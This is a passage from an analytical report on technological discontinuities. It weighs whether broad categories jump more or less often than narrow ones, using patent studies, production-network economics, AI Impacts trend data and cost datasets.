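Inventors also combine subfields, which a simple count of subfields leaves out. The number of possible pairs grows faster than the number of subfields. Five subfields make 10 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. If each of ten subfields has a separate 5 percent chance of a jump, and each pair has a separate 0.5 percent chance of producing one, including the pairs raises the chance of at least one jump from 40 percent to 52 percent. With twenty subfields, it rises from 64 percent to 86 percent.

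Combining unlike ideas usually fails, but it may still produce more breakthroughs. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) reports a 2001 study by Lee Fleming of how familiar inventors were with the combinations of technologies in their patents. Unfamiliar combinations received fewer citations from later patents on average, but the number varied more. Higher variance can make extreme successes more common despite a lower average. As a hypothetical example, if values followed a normal distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3 for familiar combinations, and a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6 for unfamiliar ones, an unfamiliar combination would be about 50 times as likely to exceed 20.

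The best-known test of whether variety leads to breakthroughs compared places. Castaldi, Frenken and Los (2015), in *Related variety, unrelated variety and technological breakthroughs*, used patents from US states between 1977 and 1999, along with the citations to them. Researchers in this area usually measure variety by entropy,

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log_2 q_i$$

where $q_i$ is the share of patents in class $i$. Unrelated variety is the entropy across broad groups of technology, and related variety is the average entropy within them. If a state's patents fall evenly into eight classes of chemistry, for example, it has 3 bits of related variety and no unrelated variety. If they fall evenly into eight classes from eight different groups, the figures are the other way round.

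Castaldi and colleagues expected related variety to increase innovation in general, because similar technologies are easier to combine. They expected unrelated variety to increase breakthroughs, and found evidence for both effects. *Relatedness, external linkages and regional innovation in Europe* (Miguelez and Moreno, 2017) reports similar results for European regions, where related variety was associated with more innovation and unrelated variety also played a role in radical innovations.

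A later study seems to weaken the case for unrelated variety. In *The Role of Relatedness and Unrelatedness for the Geography of Technological Breakthroughs*, Boschma, Miguelez and colleagues (2023) examined which technologies breakthrough patents combined in 277 European regions from 1981 to 2010. Most of the combinations were between related technologies, and almost no breakthrough combined only unrelated ones. This doesn't show that unrelated combinations are less likely to succeed, because inventors may rarely attempt them. It does suggest that a field with many closely related subfields might produce more breakthroughs than one with the same number of subfields that have little in common. A simple count of pairs would miss this difference.

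Other evidence counts more strongly against recombination as a source of breakthroughs. *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas* (2025) calls the support for it "increasingly mixed" and cites two examples. Kaplan and Vakili analysed the text of 2,384 US nanotechnology patents and found that those that started new topics were more likely to come from searching within a domain than from combining distant ones. Fontana and colleagues applied two common measures of novel combination to 230,000 physics papers from 1985 to 2005. The measures were strongly associated with interdisciplinary work but not with recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel Prize-winning papers. By contrast, *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), an economic model of research, assumes that distant combinations are rarer but more valuable, so it can't count as evidence that they are.

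*Innovation by Displacement* (2025) suggests why combinations of existing technologies might not replace them. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be new, but it would be unlikely to replace either appliance because it wouldn't do either job better. The same reasoning largely applies to discontinuities. A jump in a trend requires something to beat the previous best on one metric, and a hybrid that does two things adequately won't do that. Some combinations do beat the previous best. Sempere notes that the Newcomen steam engine put together "various disparate already existing elements", and he gave the steam engine a medium rating.

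None of these studies compared broad and narrow technologies. The regional ones compared places, and they counted influential patents, which needn't involve a jump in performance. Even if combining unrelated ideas does produce more jumps, broad categories may not benefit most, because inventors can take ideas from anywhere. Radio, for example, is a narrow category on Sempere's list, and its transistors came from outside the field. Recombination favours broad categories only to the extent that ideas move more easily within a category than between categories. If they don't, a narrow field with well-read engineers could have nearly as many useful combinations available as a broad one.

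## Why might a broad category see fewer or smaller ones?

A broad category has more parts that could improve suddenly, but each part is a smaller share of the whole. Sempere raised this point in his reply to the objection about breadth, suggesting that a 1 percent improvement might be easier to achieve in candle making than in aviation. A better wick improves most of what a candle does, while a better wing doesn't change the engines, airports or air traffic control that aviation also depends on.

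This dilution can be mild or severe, depending on how the subfields combine. It affects averages but not records, which can jump even when none of the underlying technologies do.

### How a large jump becomes a small one

Suppose one part of a technology accounts for a share $s$ of the total cost and becomes $k$ times cheaper, while everyone goes on buying the same quantities of everything. The total cost then falls by

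$$s\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

Suppose a part of a product makes up 5 percent of its cost and becomes ten times cheaper. The whole product then becomes 4.5 percent cheaper. If a dollar had been buying 3 percent more of both the part and the whole each year, the change equals about 78 years of progress in the part but about 1.6 years in the whole. A researcher would record a substantial discontinuity if they tracked the part, but would probably not notice anything if they tracked only the whole.

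Even if the same part became free, the whole would be only 5 percent cheaper, which is 1.7 years of progress. To move the whole by ten years, parts that make up about 26 percent of the cost would have to become free, and to move it by 100 years, parts that make up 95 percent. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, with running time in place of cost. After a tenfold fall in its price, the part accounts for only about 0.5 percent of the cost, so a second tenfold fall would save less than half a percent.

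The number of years of progress a saving is worth also depends on how fast the whole had been improving. If a dollar had been buying only 0.3 percent more of the whole each year, the same 4.5 percent saving would be worth about 15 years of progress, enough to count as substantial. So an improvement in a small part can cause a discontinuity in a broad field that has nearly stopped improving.

### Components and substitutes

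Economists have a general version of this calculation, called Hulten's theorem (1978). A small change in one industry's productivity changes the whole economy's output by that change multiplied by the industry's sales as a share of GDP. In an example from *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025), a technology that accounts for a fifth of spending becomes 10 percent less productive, and total output falls by about 2 percent.

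An industry's sales include what it sells to other industries, so these shares add up to more than 100 percent. *How production networks amplify economic growth* (2018) explains that the weights reflect both final consumption and which industries supply which. By the same logic, a subfield that supplies most of the others, as engines or materials might in aviation, has more influence than its share of the final product suggests.

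The theorem is exact only for very small changes, and discontinuities are not small. According to *Nonlinear Domar aggregation over transforming production networks* (2024), simply adding up the weighted changes works in general only if buyers always spend the same share of their money on each input. For the 5 percent part, that assumption gives 5 percent of 78 years, or 3.9 years. Other assumptions give very different answers. In the standard model, the new total cost as a fraction of the old one is

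$$\left(s\,k^{\eta-1} + 1 - s\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\eta}}$$

where $\eta$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers switch to whatever has become cheaper. Here is the same tenfold fall in the price of the same 5 percent part:

| How buyers respond | $\eta$ | Fall in total cost | Years of progress in the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the same quantities | 0 | 4.5% | 1.6 |
| Spend the same shares | 1 | 11% | 3.9 |
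| Switch fairly readily | 2 | 31% | 13 |
| Switch very readily | 3 | 59% | 30 |
| Switch completely | infinite | 90% | 78 |

(The values for 1 and infinity are limits of the formula.)

Dilution is severe when the subfields are components that have to work together, like wings and engines. It disappears when they are perfect substitutes, because everyone abandons the old technology for the new one. Most broad categories contain some of each, so counting their subfields isn't enough to predict the dilution.

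Most well-known cases of a small industry having an outsized effect involve damage. If buyers need the same quantity of a part whatever its price, and the part makes up 5 percent of a product's cost, a tenfold rise in its price makes the product 45 percent more expensive, while a tenfold fall saves only 4.5 percent. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) derives a similar asymmetry for GDP. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2019) estimate that such effects almost tripled the impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. They also estimate that slow-growing bottleneck industries, whose share of sales rises over time, took 20 percentage points off American productivity growth between 1948 and 2014. Both findings fit the idea that a broad field made of components is easier to hold back than to push forward.

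*Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) describes a different exception. In its model, firms carry debt and have imperfect information, and the effect of a shock depends on an industry's connections, not its size. A small, well-connected subfield might matter a great deal in such an economy. However, this is a theoretical result about finance, and nobody has tested it on technological jumps.

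### How much averaging smooths a trend

Breadth shrinks each jump, and it also lets good and bad years in different subfields offset each other. If $n$ equal parts have independent ups and downs of typical size $\sigma$, their average has ups and downs of typical size $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, shows how strong this effect would be in an economy of equal firms. He puts the yearly volatility of a firm at about 12 percent. With a million equal, independent firms, GDP volatility would be 0.012 percent, compared with an actual figure of around 1 percent. Gabaix argues that firms are too unequal for their shocks to cancel, whereas most economists had attributed GDP fluctuations to shocks that hit everyone at once. Firm sizes roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second-largest firm is about half the size of the largest, the third-largest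 a third, and so on. With sizes distributed this way, volatility declines with the number of firms $n$ as $1/\ln n$, far more slowly than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ for equal firms.

Using the 2008 sales of American firms, he predicts productivity volatility of 0.63 percent before any amplification. An economy of about 360 equal-sized firms would have the same volatility, although the United States has millions of firms. He also finds that shocks to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in output growth. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) use the same mechanism to help explain why smaller countries have more volatile economies.

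A technology with one dominant subfield should behave similarly. Suppose a category has ten subfields, one of which accounts for 55 percent of the cost and the others for 5 percent each. If the dominant subfield becomes ten times cheaper and buyers' quantities don't change, the whole category gains about 23 years of progress at a rate of 3 percent a year. The same jump in any other subfield gains it 1.6 years. Although the category has ten subfields, its costs behave more like those of a category with about three.

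Averaging also smooths the broad category's trend, so a small jump is easier to see. This matters if a discontinuity has to be a clear departure from the trend. But the smoothing only partly makes up for dilution, because a jump in one of $n$ equal parts shrinks by a factor of $n$, while the noise shrinks by a factor of only $\sqrt{n}$. In a field of 25 equal parts, a jump that is ten times the usual noise in its own part is only twice the usual noise in the whole field.

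Gabaix studied ordinary business fluctuations, and a standard deviation is a poor guide to very rare events. For discontinuities, what matters is how much rarer huge jumps are than merely large ones.

### Counting against dilution

A simple model can combine dilution with the counting argument, which held that more subfields mean more chances. The derivation is this report's own.

Suppose that a category has $n$ equal subfields and that each has an average of $q$ jumps per century. Measure the size of a jump, $X$, in years of progress, and suppose that sizes follow a power law:

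$$P(X > x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-a}$$

where $x_0$ is the smallest jump and $x$ is at least that big. The exponent $a$ describes how quickly large jumps become rare. If $a$ is 1, jumps of more than 100 years are a tenth as common as jumps of more than 10 years. If $a$ is 2, they are a hundredth as common.

Suppose also that buyers keep their spending shares constant and that all the subfields had been improving at the same rate. A jump of $X$ years in one subfield then moves the whole by $X/n$ years. To move the whole by more than $y$ years, the jump has to exceed $ny$ years in its own subfield. The expected number of such jumps per century is

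$$n \cdot q\left(\frac{ny}{x_0}\right)^{-a} = q\left(\frac{y}{x_0}\right)^{-a} n^{\,1-a}$$

Breadth enters only through the last factor, $n^{1-a}$. It gives the number of jumps of a fixed size in a broad category for every one in a category with a single subfield:

| Exponent $a$ | 5 subfields | 20 subfields |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

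The extra chances for a jump and the dilution of each jump cancel when $a$ is exactly 1. Broad categories have more discontinuities if huge jumps are more common than $a = 1$ implies, and fewer if huge jumps are rarer.

This also holds when the subfields are unequal. With shares $s_i$, the factor becomes $\sum s_i^a$, which is 1 when $a$ is 1 because the shares add up to 1. For other values of $a$, a dominant subfield makes the category behave like a narrower one. When $a$ is 2, the category with the 55 percent subfield would have about a third as many jumps as a category with a single subfield, while one with ten equal subfields would have a tenth as many.

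There isn't a good estimate of $a$. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities that AI Impacts found, 39 were larger than 100 years. Under a power law, that implies an $a$ of about 0.35, and a category with ten subfields would have between four and five times as many discontinuities as a category with one. But 0.35 is almost certainly too low, because the researchers looked for big jumps, and some of the biggest come from centuries when the trend was slow or hardly known. For example, Columbus's second voyage was faster than his first, which counts as a jump of 1,465 years in the speed of crossing the Atlantic. AI Impacts expects that the reasons weren't technological, and mentions chance, the crew's experience and the fact that they were aiming for that destination this time.

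Sempere's ratings suggest a higher $a$. If he judged size relative to the whole field, and his broad categories have five times as many subfields as his narrow ones, then the tie in big discontinuities implies that $a$ is 1. But the tie's margin of error is wide enough that values well above or below 1 would also fit.

The result depends as much on the other assumptions as on the exponent $a$. If the subfields are components that buyers need in fixed quantities, no jump, however large, in a component that makes up a twentieth of the whole can advance the whole by ten years of progress at 3 percent a year. Dilution then outweighs the extra chances for a jump whatever $a$ is. If the subfields are close substitutes, there is less dilution, and the extra chances outweigh it more easily. They also outweigh it if even the smallest jumps are large enough to still count after dilution.

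Causes that several subfields share weaken both the argument that broad categories see more discontinuities and the argument that they see fewer. They weaken the second because a new material that improves every subfield at once produces a jump that isn't diluted. With ten subfields and an $a$ of 2, a broad category would have a tenth as many jumps of a given size as a narrow one if each jump affected only one subfield. If half of the jumps affected all ten subfields together, it would have 55 percent as many.

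### When one technology overtakes another

Everything so far concerns averages. Records work differently, because only the best example counts.

Grace's intuition in 2020 was that narrow trends should be jumpier than broad ones because their jumps would average out in the broader trend, though she wasn't sure this made sense. For example, the top speed of a Volkswagen should be jumpier than that of any car, which should be jumpier than that of any transport. A broad record does miss many narrow jumps. If Volkswagen suddenly builds a car 50 miles per hour faster than its last one, the record for cars won't change as long as a Ferrari is still faster. But Grace also had a counterexample, in which a narrow trend rises smoothly from below and overtakes the leader, so the broad record changes abruptly although neither narrow trend does.

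An example with made-up numbers shows how large this effect can be. Technology A starts at 100 units and improves by 1 percent a year. Technology B starts at 1 unit and improves by 20 percent a year, but some other limitation keeps it from competing until year 35. By then, A has reached about 142 units and B about 591. When B enters, the record more than quadruples. That increase would have taken about 143 years at A's pace, so B's entry is a large discontinuity in the broad record. A researcher who plotted A and B separately would see two smooth curves.

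The limitation accounts for most of the jump. Without it, B would have overtaken A in year 27 and put the record only about 5 years ahead of trend. (The record would then grow by 20 percent a year instead of 1 percent, and in yearly data each of the next two years would look like a jump of about 17 years, until the faster pace counted as the new trend.) After the curves cross, every further year that B has to wait adds about 17 years to the eventual discontinuity:

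| Year in which B enters | Size of the jump in the broad record |
|---|---|
| 27 | 5 years |
| 30 | 57 years |
| 35 | 143 years |
| 40 | 230 years |

A broad record is most likely to jump when it allows any kind of technology but sets a strict requirement for taking part. The speed record for crossing the Atlantic is an example, because it is open to any vehicle that can cross an ocean.

### Crossing the Atlantic

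Passenger liners had been gradually getting faster for about eighty years when John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919. Their modified bomber took about 16 hours and averaged 106 knots, around four times the liners' record. AI Impacts measures this as a jump of 351 years.

In 1919 aeroplanes became able to stay in the air for the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the Atlantic. They had not suddenly become faster. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and shows no jump of even ten years' progress before 1956. Grace notes that the Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners didn't average until 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean in 1903, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, and probably not ahead at all if she had compared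 its average speed with theirs. The gap opened up over the next sixteen years, as aeroplanes got faster but still couldn't cross the ocean.

The figure of 351 years is less certain than the explanation. *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives a steamship crossing time of more than 10 days in the late 1830s and about 6 days by the 1870s, so speeds grew by roughly 1.4 percent a year. If that growth had continued, a fourfold increase would have taken about 100 years. Subtracting the decade since the last liner record leaves a discontinuity of about 90 years. This estimate is crude because it relies on two approximate crossing times, but it would move the flight from well inside the "large" category to just outside it.

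Missiles caused an even bigger jump in 1957, when the Soviet R-7 became the first intercontinental ballistic missile to pass a test. Until then, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship or aeroplane. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7's speed at about 10,000 knots and the size of the jump at about 500 years. The time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York fell from around 14 hours to around 24 minutes.

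Range and speed are separate properties in an aeroplane but not in a ballistic missile, which is unpowered for most of its flight and travels like a thrown stone. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance it can cover is

$$R = \frac{v^2}{g}$$

where $v$ is its speed when the engine stops and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile that can cross an ocean therefore has to be extremely fast. Grace calculates that it would need to cover the ground at about 7,000 knots to make even the shortest Atlantic crossing. To keep the discontinuity below 100 years, it would have had to cover the ground at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

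This didn't make a jump inevitable. If aeroplanes had improved as quickly as rockets, they might have been nearly as fast by the time a rocket could cross the ocean. But rockets were improving faster, and Grace points out that someone who followed both trends could have predicted the jump. This predictability makes overtaking unusual among causes of discontinuities. A forecaster who follows the narrow trends as well as the broad record might get years of warning, while extrapolating the broad record alone gives none.

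The transatlantic telegraph has a similar history. People already used telegraphs on land, but messages from New York to London went by ship and took over a week until the first cable opened in 1858. AI Impacts counts that as a discontinuity of 2,085 years for a 140-character message. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. A metric based on long letters might show no discontinuity in 1858.

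These crossings account for four of the ten events on AI Impacts' list of large, robust discontinuities: two telegraph cables, the flight and the missile. Each technology already worked over shorter distances. Four in ten is a large share, but the researchers chose to study three closely related transatlantic trends, so it is weak evidence about how common overtaking is in general.

### Altitude with and without passengers

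Altitude records allow a rough comparison between a broader record and a narrower one. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2020) tracks the greatest height reached by any man-made object, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) tracks the greatest reached by a person. Both cover balloons, aircraft and spacecraft, but only the record for objects includes shells and unmanned rockets.

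After the balloon flight of 1803, the record for objects had four discontinuities of more than ten years:

| Year | What set the record | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range cannon | 227 years |
| 1942 | V-2 rocket | 120 years |
| 1944 | V-2 rocket | 11 years |
| 1957 | Pellets that a rocket and explosive charges launched into orbit around the sun | 35 years |

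The altitude record for people had one discontinuity, when Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961. His flight was worth 23 years of progress at the previous rate, but only 5 at the faster rate set by the X-15, an American rocket plane. The comparison leaves out the 1803 flight itself, which was an enormous jump in the record for objects. In the record for people, that flight narrowly beat Inca climbers, who had reached 6,739 metres in about 1500. AI Impacts didn't try to measure the size of that jump because nobody knows the earlier trend in Inca mountaineering.

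The broader record has more discontinuities largely because new kinds of technology could enter it. The known records for guns rose in a fairly straight line and stayed well below those for balloons until around 1900. By 1918, the Paris Gun could shoot a shell several times higher than anyone had gone in a balloon, but it never entered the record for people because nobody could ride in a shell. Rockets then overtook guns. Grace suggests that even the 1957 pellets would have been less surprising to someone who had extrapolated from the earlier liquid-fuelled rockets.

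This is only one pair of trends, and the researchers may have missed earlier guns or unmanned balloons that would make the Paris Gun's jump smaller. The two trends also differ in more than breadth, since a person is much harder to carry than a pellet.

Many technologies overtake a rival without causing a discontinuity. Propeller aircraft took the altitude record for people from balloons and held it from 1923 to 1927. The change didn't cause a jump, although progress was faster from then on. Wheel-driven cars held the land speed record through 1963 and, according to AI Impacts, have not held it since 1964. The jet cars that replaced them brought the change in growth rate described earlier, but no substantial jump from the long-run trend. Neither aircraft nor jet cars were kept out of competition for long while they improved, so they took the lead soon after they became good enough.

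### Metrics that start from zero

Narrow metrics have more of one kind of jump, which occurs when something first exists. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* uses the example of the Xootr, a brand of scooter. When the factory finished its first Xootr, the number of Xootrs went from zero to one. The jump was worth infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate, which was zero. The total number of scooters also went from zero to one, but only once, whereas every new brand starts from zero.

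AI Impacts leaves these jumps out of its count because they are common and mostly uninteresting. Its researchers argue that a new technology with an important new ability would also cause a jump in some broader metric on which people had already been making progress. They admit that they may not have looked properly at very broad metrics, and say a counterexample would change their minds.

A forecaster who counted first appearances as discontinuities would find far more of them in narrow categories than in broad ones, because there are many more narrow things to invent. The aeroplane speed record went from zero to about 30 miles per hour in 1903, which would count as an infinite jump. In the broader category of Atlantic crossings, ships held the speed record for another sixteen years.

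## What do measured trends and patent data show?

Whether a broad category should have more discontinuities or fewer depends on quantities that nobody has measured well, such as how often subfields jump together. Historical data could answer the question more directly. The ideal dataset would contain measured trends for a few hundred broad and narrow fields, chosen without regard to whether they had ever jumped, but nobody appears to have built one. Existing datasets either record jumps in a few dozen hand-picked trends or give estimates of average rates of progress for many more technologies.

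### Trends by type of metric

AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends by level, from technical to societal, and also by how much of a technology's purpose the metric captures. A "feature" is a good quality that falls well short of the purpose of most work in the area, such as the size of a ship. A "performance proxy" comes close to the purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person can gin in a day. A "value proxy", such as the price of books, also takes costs into account. AI Impacts reports these results:

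| Type of metric | Trends | Share with a discontinuity | Discontinuities per trend | Share with a large one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product feature | 16 | 81% | 4.6 | 69% |
| Technical feature | 8 | 50% | 1.0 | 38% |
| Product performance | 6 | 33% | 0.3 | 0% |
| All rarer types | 8 | 13% | 0.6 | 13% |

The bottom row of the table includes the metrics for whole industries and societies, so more inclusive measures seem to be smoother. All five discontinuities in that row came from one trend, which must be the number of books produced in Western Europe. That trend has a data point only every fifty or a hundred years. Grace thinks it is unsurprising that such a noisy trend is occasionally a century ahead of the best-fitting curve.

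But neither way of sorting the metrics measures breadth, and the rows differ in both respects at once. Among features, product metrics had discontinuities more often than technical ones (81 percent against 50 percent, p = 0.17 by Fisher's exact test), the opposite of what we would expect if higher-level metrics had smoother trends. Among product metrics, features had discontinuities more often than measures of performance (81 percent against 33 percent, p = 0.05).

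Even these p-values are too low, because many of the trends are near-copies of each other. The 16 product features include four records for the height of structures, two for the size of warships and three for the speed of crossing the Atlantic, and all nine had discontinuities. Going by the counts in the case studies, the eight technical features include three measures of particle accelerators, none of which jumped, and two measures of how much a material can slow light, one of which did. Counting each of these groups once changes the comparison:

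- Product features had a discontinuity in 7 cases out of 10, or 70 percent.
- Technical features had one in 4 cases out of 5, or 80 percent.

Some of the other product features may overlap too, so the 70 percent is approximate. But the 31-point gap between product and technical features has disappeared. The gap between product features and product performance remains, at 70 percent against 33 percent, but its p-value rises to 0.30.

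The average of 4.6 discontinuities per product feature is even more fragile. Structure heights and warship sizes account for 42 of the 73 discontinuities in that row. Of those 42, the two warship trends contribute 17, all of which disappear if the researcher uses the hyperbola instead.

Selection probably also affected the rows differently. AI Impacts usually started with a famous invention and then looked for a metric it might have changed. For penicillin, the researchers tried four: syphilis cases, syphilis deaths, the effectiveness of treatment, and the cost of treatment, including side effects. None showed a discontinuity, and the four make up more than a quarter of the 14 trends in the bottom two rows. The trends also cover very different lengths of time. The height records go back thousands of years, while the trend in image-recognition errors covers 2010 to 2012.

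If overall performance really is smoother than individual features, dilution might be the reason, since a jump in one feature can be averaged out by the others, just as a jump in one subfield can be within a broad category. The Paris Gun of 1918 fired a shell about 25 miles up, while the previous record for a gun known to the researchers was about 1 mile. The design sacrificed almost everything else that makes artillery useful: the payload was small, the barrel needed frequent replacement, and the gun could hit only city-sized targets. Grace suggests that such a weapon may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. A metric that combined height with accuracy and payload would have shown a much smaller jump, or perhaps none.

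Effort could explain the difference equally well. Engineers work constantly on a product's main function, so it may improve in small steps, while a neglected feature can improve suddenly once someone works on it. Grace lists this as an open question.

She also asks whether trends become more continuous as they depend on more parts. If so, the maximum energy density of fuel might be jumpier than the maximum power of an engine, which might be jumpier than the top speed of a car. She finds this idea intuitive, and it is close to the idea that breadth smooths progress. But she notes that the eight trends closest to basic physics, which should depend on the fewest parts, were not especially jumpy.

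### Buildings inside structures

Comparing nested categories on a single metric avoids some of these problems. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks the tallest buildings, the tallest freestanding structures and the tallest structures of any kind on land. Every building is a freestanding structure, but towers and monuments count as freestanding structures without being buildings. The broadest category adds masts that need guy wires to stay up. The table shows every discontinuity since 1884 in the records for the tallest ever built, in years of progress:

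| Structure | All structures | Freestanding | Buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Monument, 1884 | 106 | 106 | not eligible |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | not eligible |
| Singer Building, 1908 | none | none | 383 |
| Metropolitan Life Tower, 1909 | none | none | 320 |
| Empire State Building, 1931 | 19 | 19 | 10 |
| KVLY television mast, 1963 | 20 | not eligible | not eligible |
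| Taipei 101, 2004 | none | none | 13 |
| Burj Khalifa, 2009–10 | none | 32 | 90 |

The broadest and middle records each had four discontinuities, and the narrowest had five. Two in each record were large. So breadth made almost no difference to the number of discontinuities, although it changed which ones appeared.

A jump in a narrow category may not appear in a broader one. At 187 metres, the Singer Building was 383 years ahead of the trend for buildings, but the Eiffel Tower had already stood at 300 metres for 19 years. The Burj Khalifa was 90 years ahead among buildings and 32 among freestanding structures, but less than ten years ahead among all structures, because masts had reached 629 metres in 1963. Conversely, the KVLY mast and the Eiffel Tower produced jumps in the broader records that don't appear in the record for buildings.

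This is only one family of records, and some events appear in more than one of them. The building heights also exclude antennae, while the other records include them. Still, the near-tie fits the idea that broad records gain about as many jumps from new kinds of entrant as they lose by leaving out everything below the leader.

A change in definition unrelated to breadth can matter far more. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the record for the tallest freestanding structure *ever built*, but only 54 years ahead of the record for the tallest *still standing*. The all-time record had risen only from 146.5 metres to 169.3 metres in the more than four thousand years since the Egyptian pyramids. The standing record had fallen when old church spires were damaged, and builders had been raising it again. That recovery adds three discontinuities, the cathedral at Beauvais in 1569 and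 the churches of St Nikolai and Rouen in the 1870s, all of them shorter than structures that had stood centuries before. A researcher comparing a broad category with a narrow one would therefore have to define both records in the same way.

### Telecommunications

Communication cables offer another nested pair. The usual measure of their performance is the bandwidth–distance product, the number of bits a link carries per second multiplied by the distance it can carry them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no discontinuity of even ten years in this measure, either for all technologies from 1840 to 2015 or for optical fibre alone from 1975 to 2000. The total bandwidth of all the cables under the Atlantic was also free of discontinuities from 1956 to 2018. (A note from 2023 warns of uncorrected errors in the analysis, but says that they probably don't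 affect the conclusion.)

The result for all technologies depends on the expected growth curve. If the researcher expects exponential growth, the arrival of optical fibre is a 27-year discontinuity, and two or three later developments may also count. None of them is a discontinuity if the researcher expects the growth rate itself to grow exponentially, a curve that fits the data better.

The size of the step from copper to fibre also depends on which systems are in the data. The most advanced coaxial system of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second, with about 1 kilometre between repeaters, the devices that boost the signal. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits per second, but its repeaters could be 10 kilometres apart. Multiplying speed by distance gives 274 for the coaxial system and 450 for the fibre one, so fibre was about 1.6 times as good on this measure. The measure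 had been growing by 11 percent a year, so the step was equal to about five years of progress.

Fibre took over the record for the broad category without a jump. It entered the market when it was only slightly better than copper, whereas the aeroplane was already several times faster than ships when it first crossed the Atlantic. But comparing the broad and narrow trends provides little evidence about the effect of breadth, since neither trend jumped and the narrow one covers only 25 years.

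The Atlantic total grew unusually fast between 1996 and 2001, then stagnated for about 15 years. AI Impacts suspects that the cause was overinvestment during the dot-com bubble, which would make this an example of investment changing the pace of a whole field at once.

### How noisy are costs?

Cost data cover more technologies and don't come from a search for discontinuities. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data were available, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. For each, they estimated $\mu$, the average yearly fall in the logarithm of cost, and $K$, the standard deviation of the yearly changes around that average. A $\mu$ of 0.10 means that costs fall by about 10 percent a year.

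These two numbers show how surprising a discontinuity would be. To put a technology ten years ahead of trend in one year, its log cost has to fall by an extra $10\mu$. Dividing by the usual noise gives

$$z = \frac{10\mu}{K}$$

the number of standard deviations that the jump requires. Farmer and Lafond don't calculate this, but their estimates make it easy to do:

| Technology | $\mu$ | $K$ | How many times cheaper, beyond the trend | $z$ |
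|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary aluminium | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Milk (US) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 10 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7 | 7 |
| DRAM computer memory | 0.45 | 0.38 | 90 | 12 |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 4,400 | 10 |

If the noise follows a normal distribution, as Farmer and Lafond assume, a change of more than five standard deviations in the right direction should happen less than once in three million years. Only aluminium has a realistic chance of a ten-year discontinuity, perhaps once every century or two. That discontinuity might be a temporary drop in price that no new technology caused.

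A ten-year jump in milk takes an unexpected fall of only 18 percent in its cost, while one in DNA sequencing takes a 4,400-fold fall. Noise rises with the speed of the trend, but not by enough to compensate for this. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that

$$K \approx 0.02 + 0.76\mu$$

They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that rapid improvement may amplify fluctuations. On this line, a technology that improves by 1 percent a year needs a shock of about 3.6 standard deviations to jump ten years ahead, compared with about 12.5 for one that improves by 50 percent a year. Unless extreme shocks are more common than the normal distribution implies, ten-year discontinuities in cost should occur almost entirely in technologies that are barely improving.

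Farmer and Lafond looked for signs of such extreme shocks in their forecast errors and found little evidence of them. This is some evidence against frequent jumps in cost, but not strong evidence against rare ones, because the 53 histories add up to only about 1,000 years of data. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 large, robust discontinuities per trend per year. At that rate, the expected number in the whole dataset is about one, and there is a 37 percent chance of none. Many of the figures are also averages over a year, so a sudden mid-year price cut would look like two smaller ones.

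The dataset is even less suitable for comparing broad and narrow categories, because 39 of the 53 technologies are individual chemicals or metals. The clearest example of a broad technology is the American automobile, with a $\mu$ of 0.08 and a $K$ of 0.05. The line above predicts a $K$ of about 0.08 for that rate of improvement, so the automobile was less noisy than predicted. This is consistent with the idea that averaging over many parts smooths a broad technology's progress, but it is only one case, and milk and several chemicals were also less noisy than the line predicts.

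Other work on costs forecasts average progress. Nagy and colleagues (2013) used nearly the same data to compare forecasting rules, and according to Farmer and Lafond, two rules did best, with roughly equal results. These were Moore's law, which in its general form has costs fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, which has them fall by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two rules usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts. If bursts of production caused most surprises in cost, Wright's law should have avoided many of the errors that Moore's law made, but it did only slightly better.

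Wright's original evidence couldn't have shown discontinuities caused by new inventions. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out that he studied how the cost of building specific aeroplane designs fell as factories made more of them, not improvements that came from new designs.

### Dilution in electricity costs

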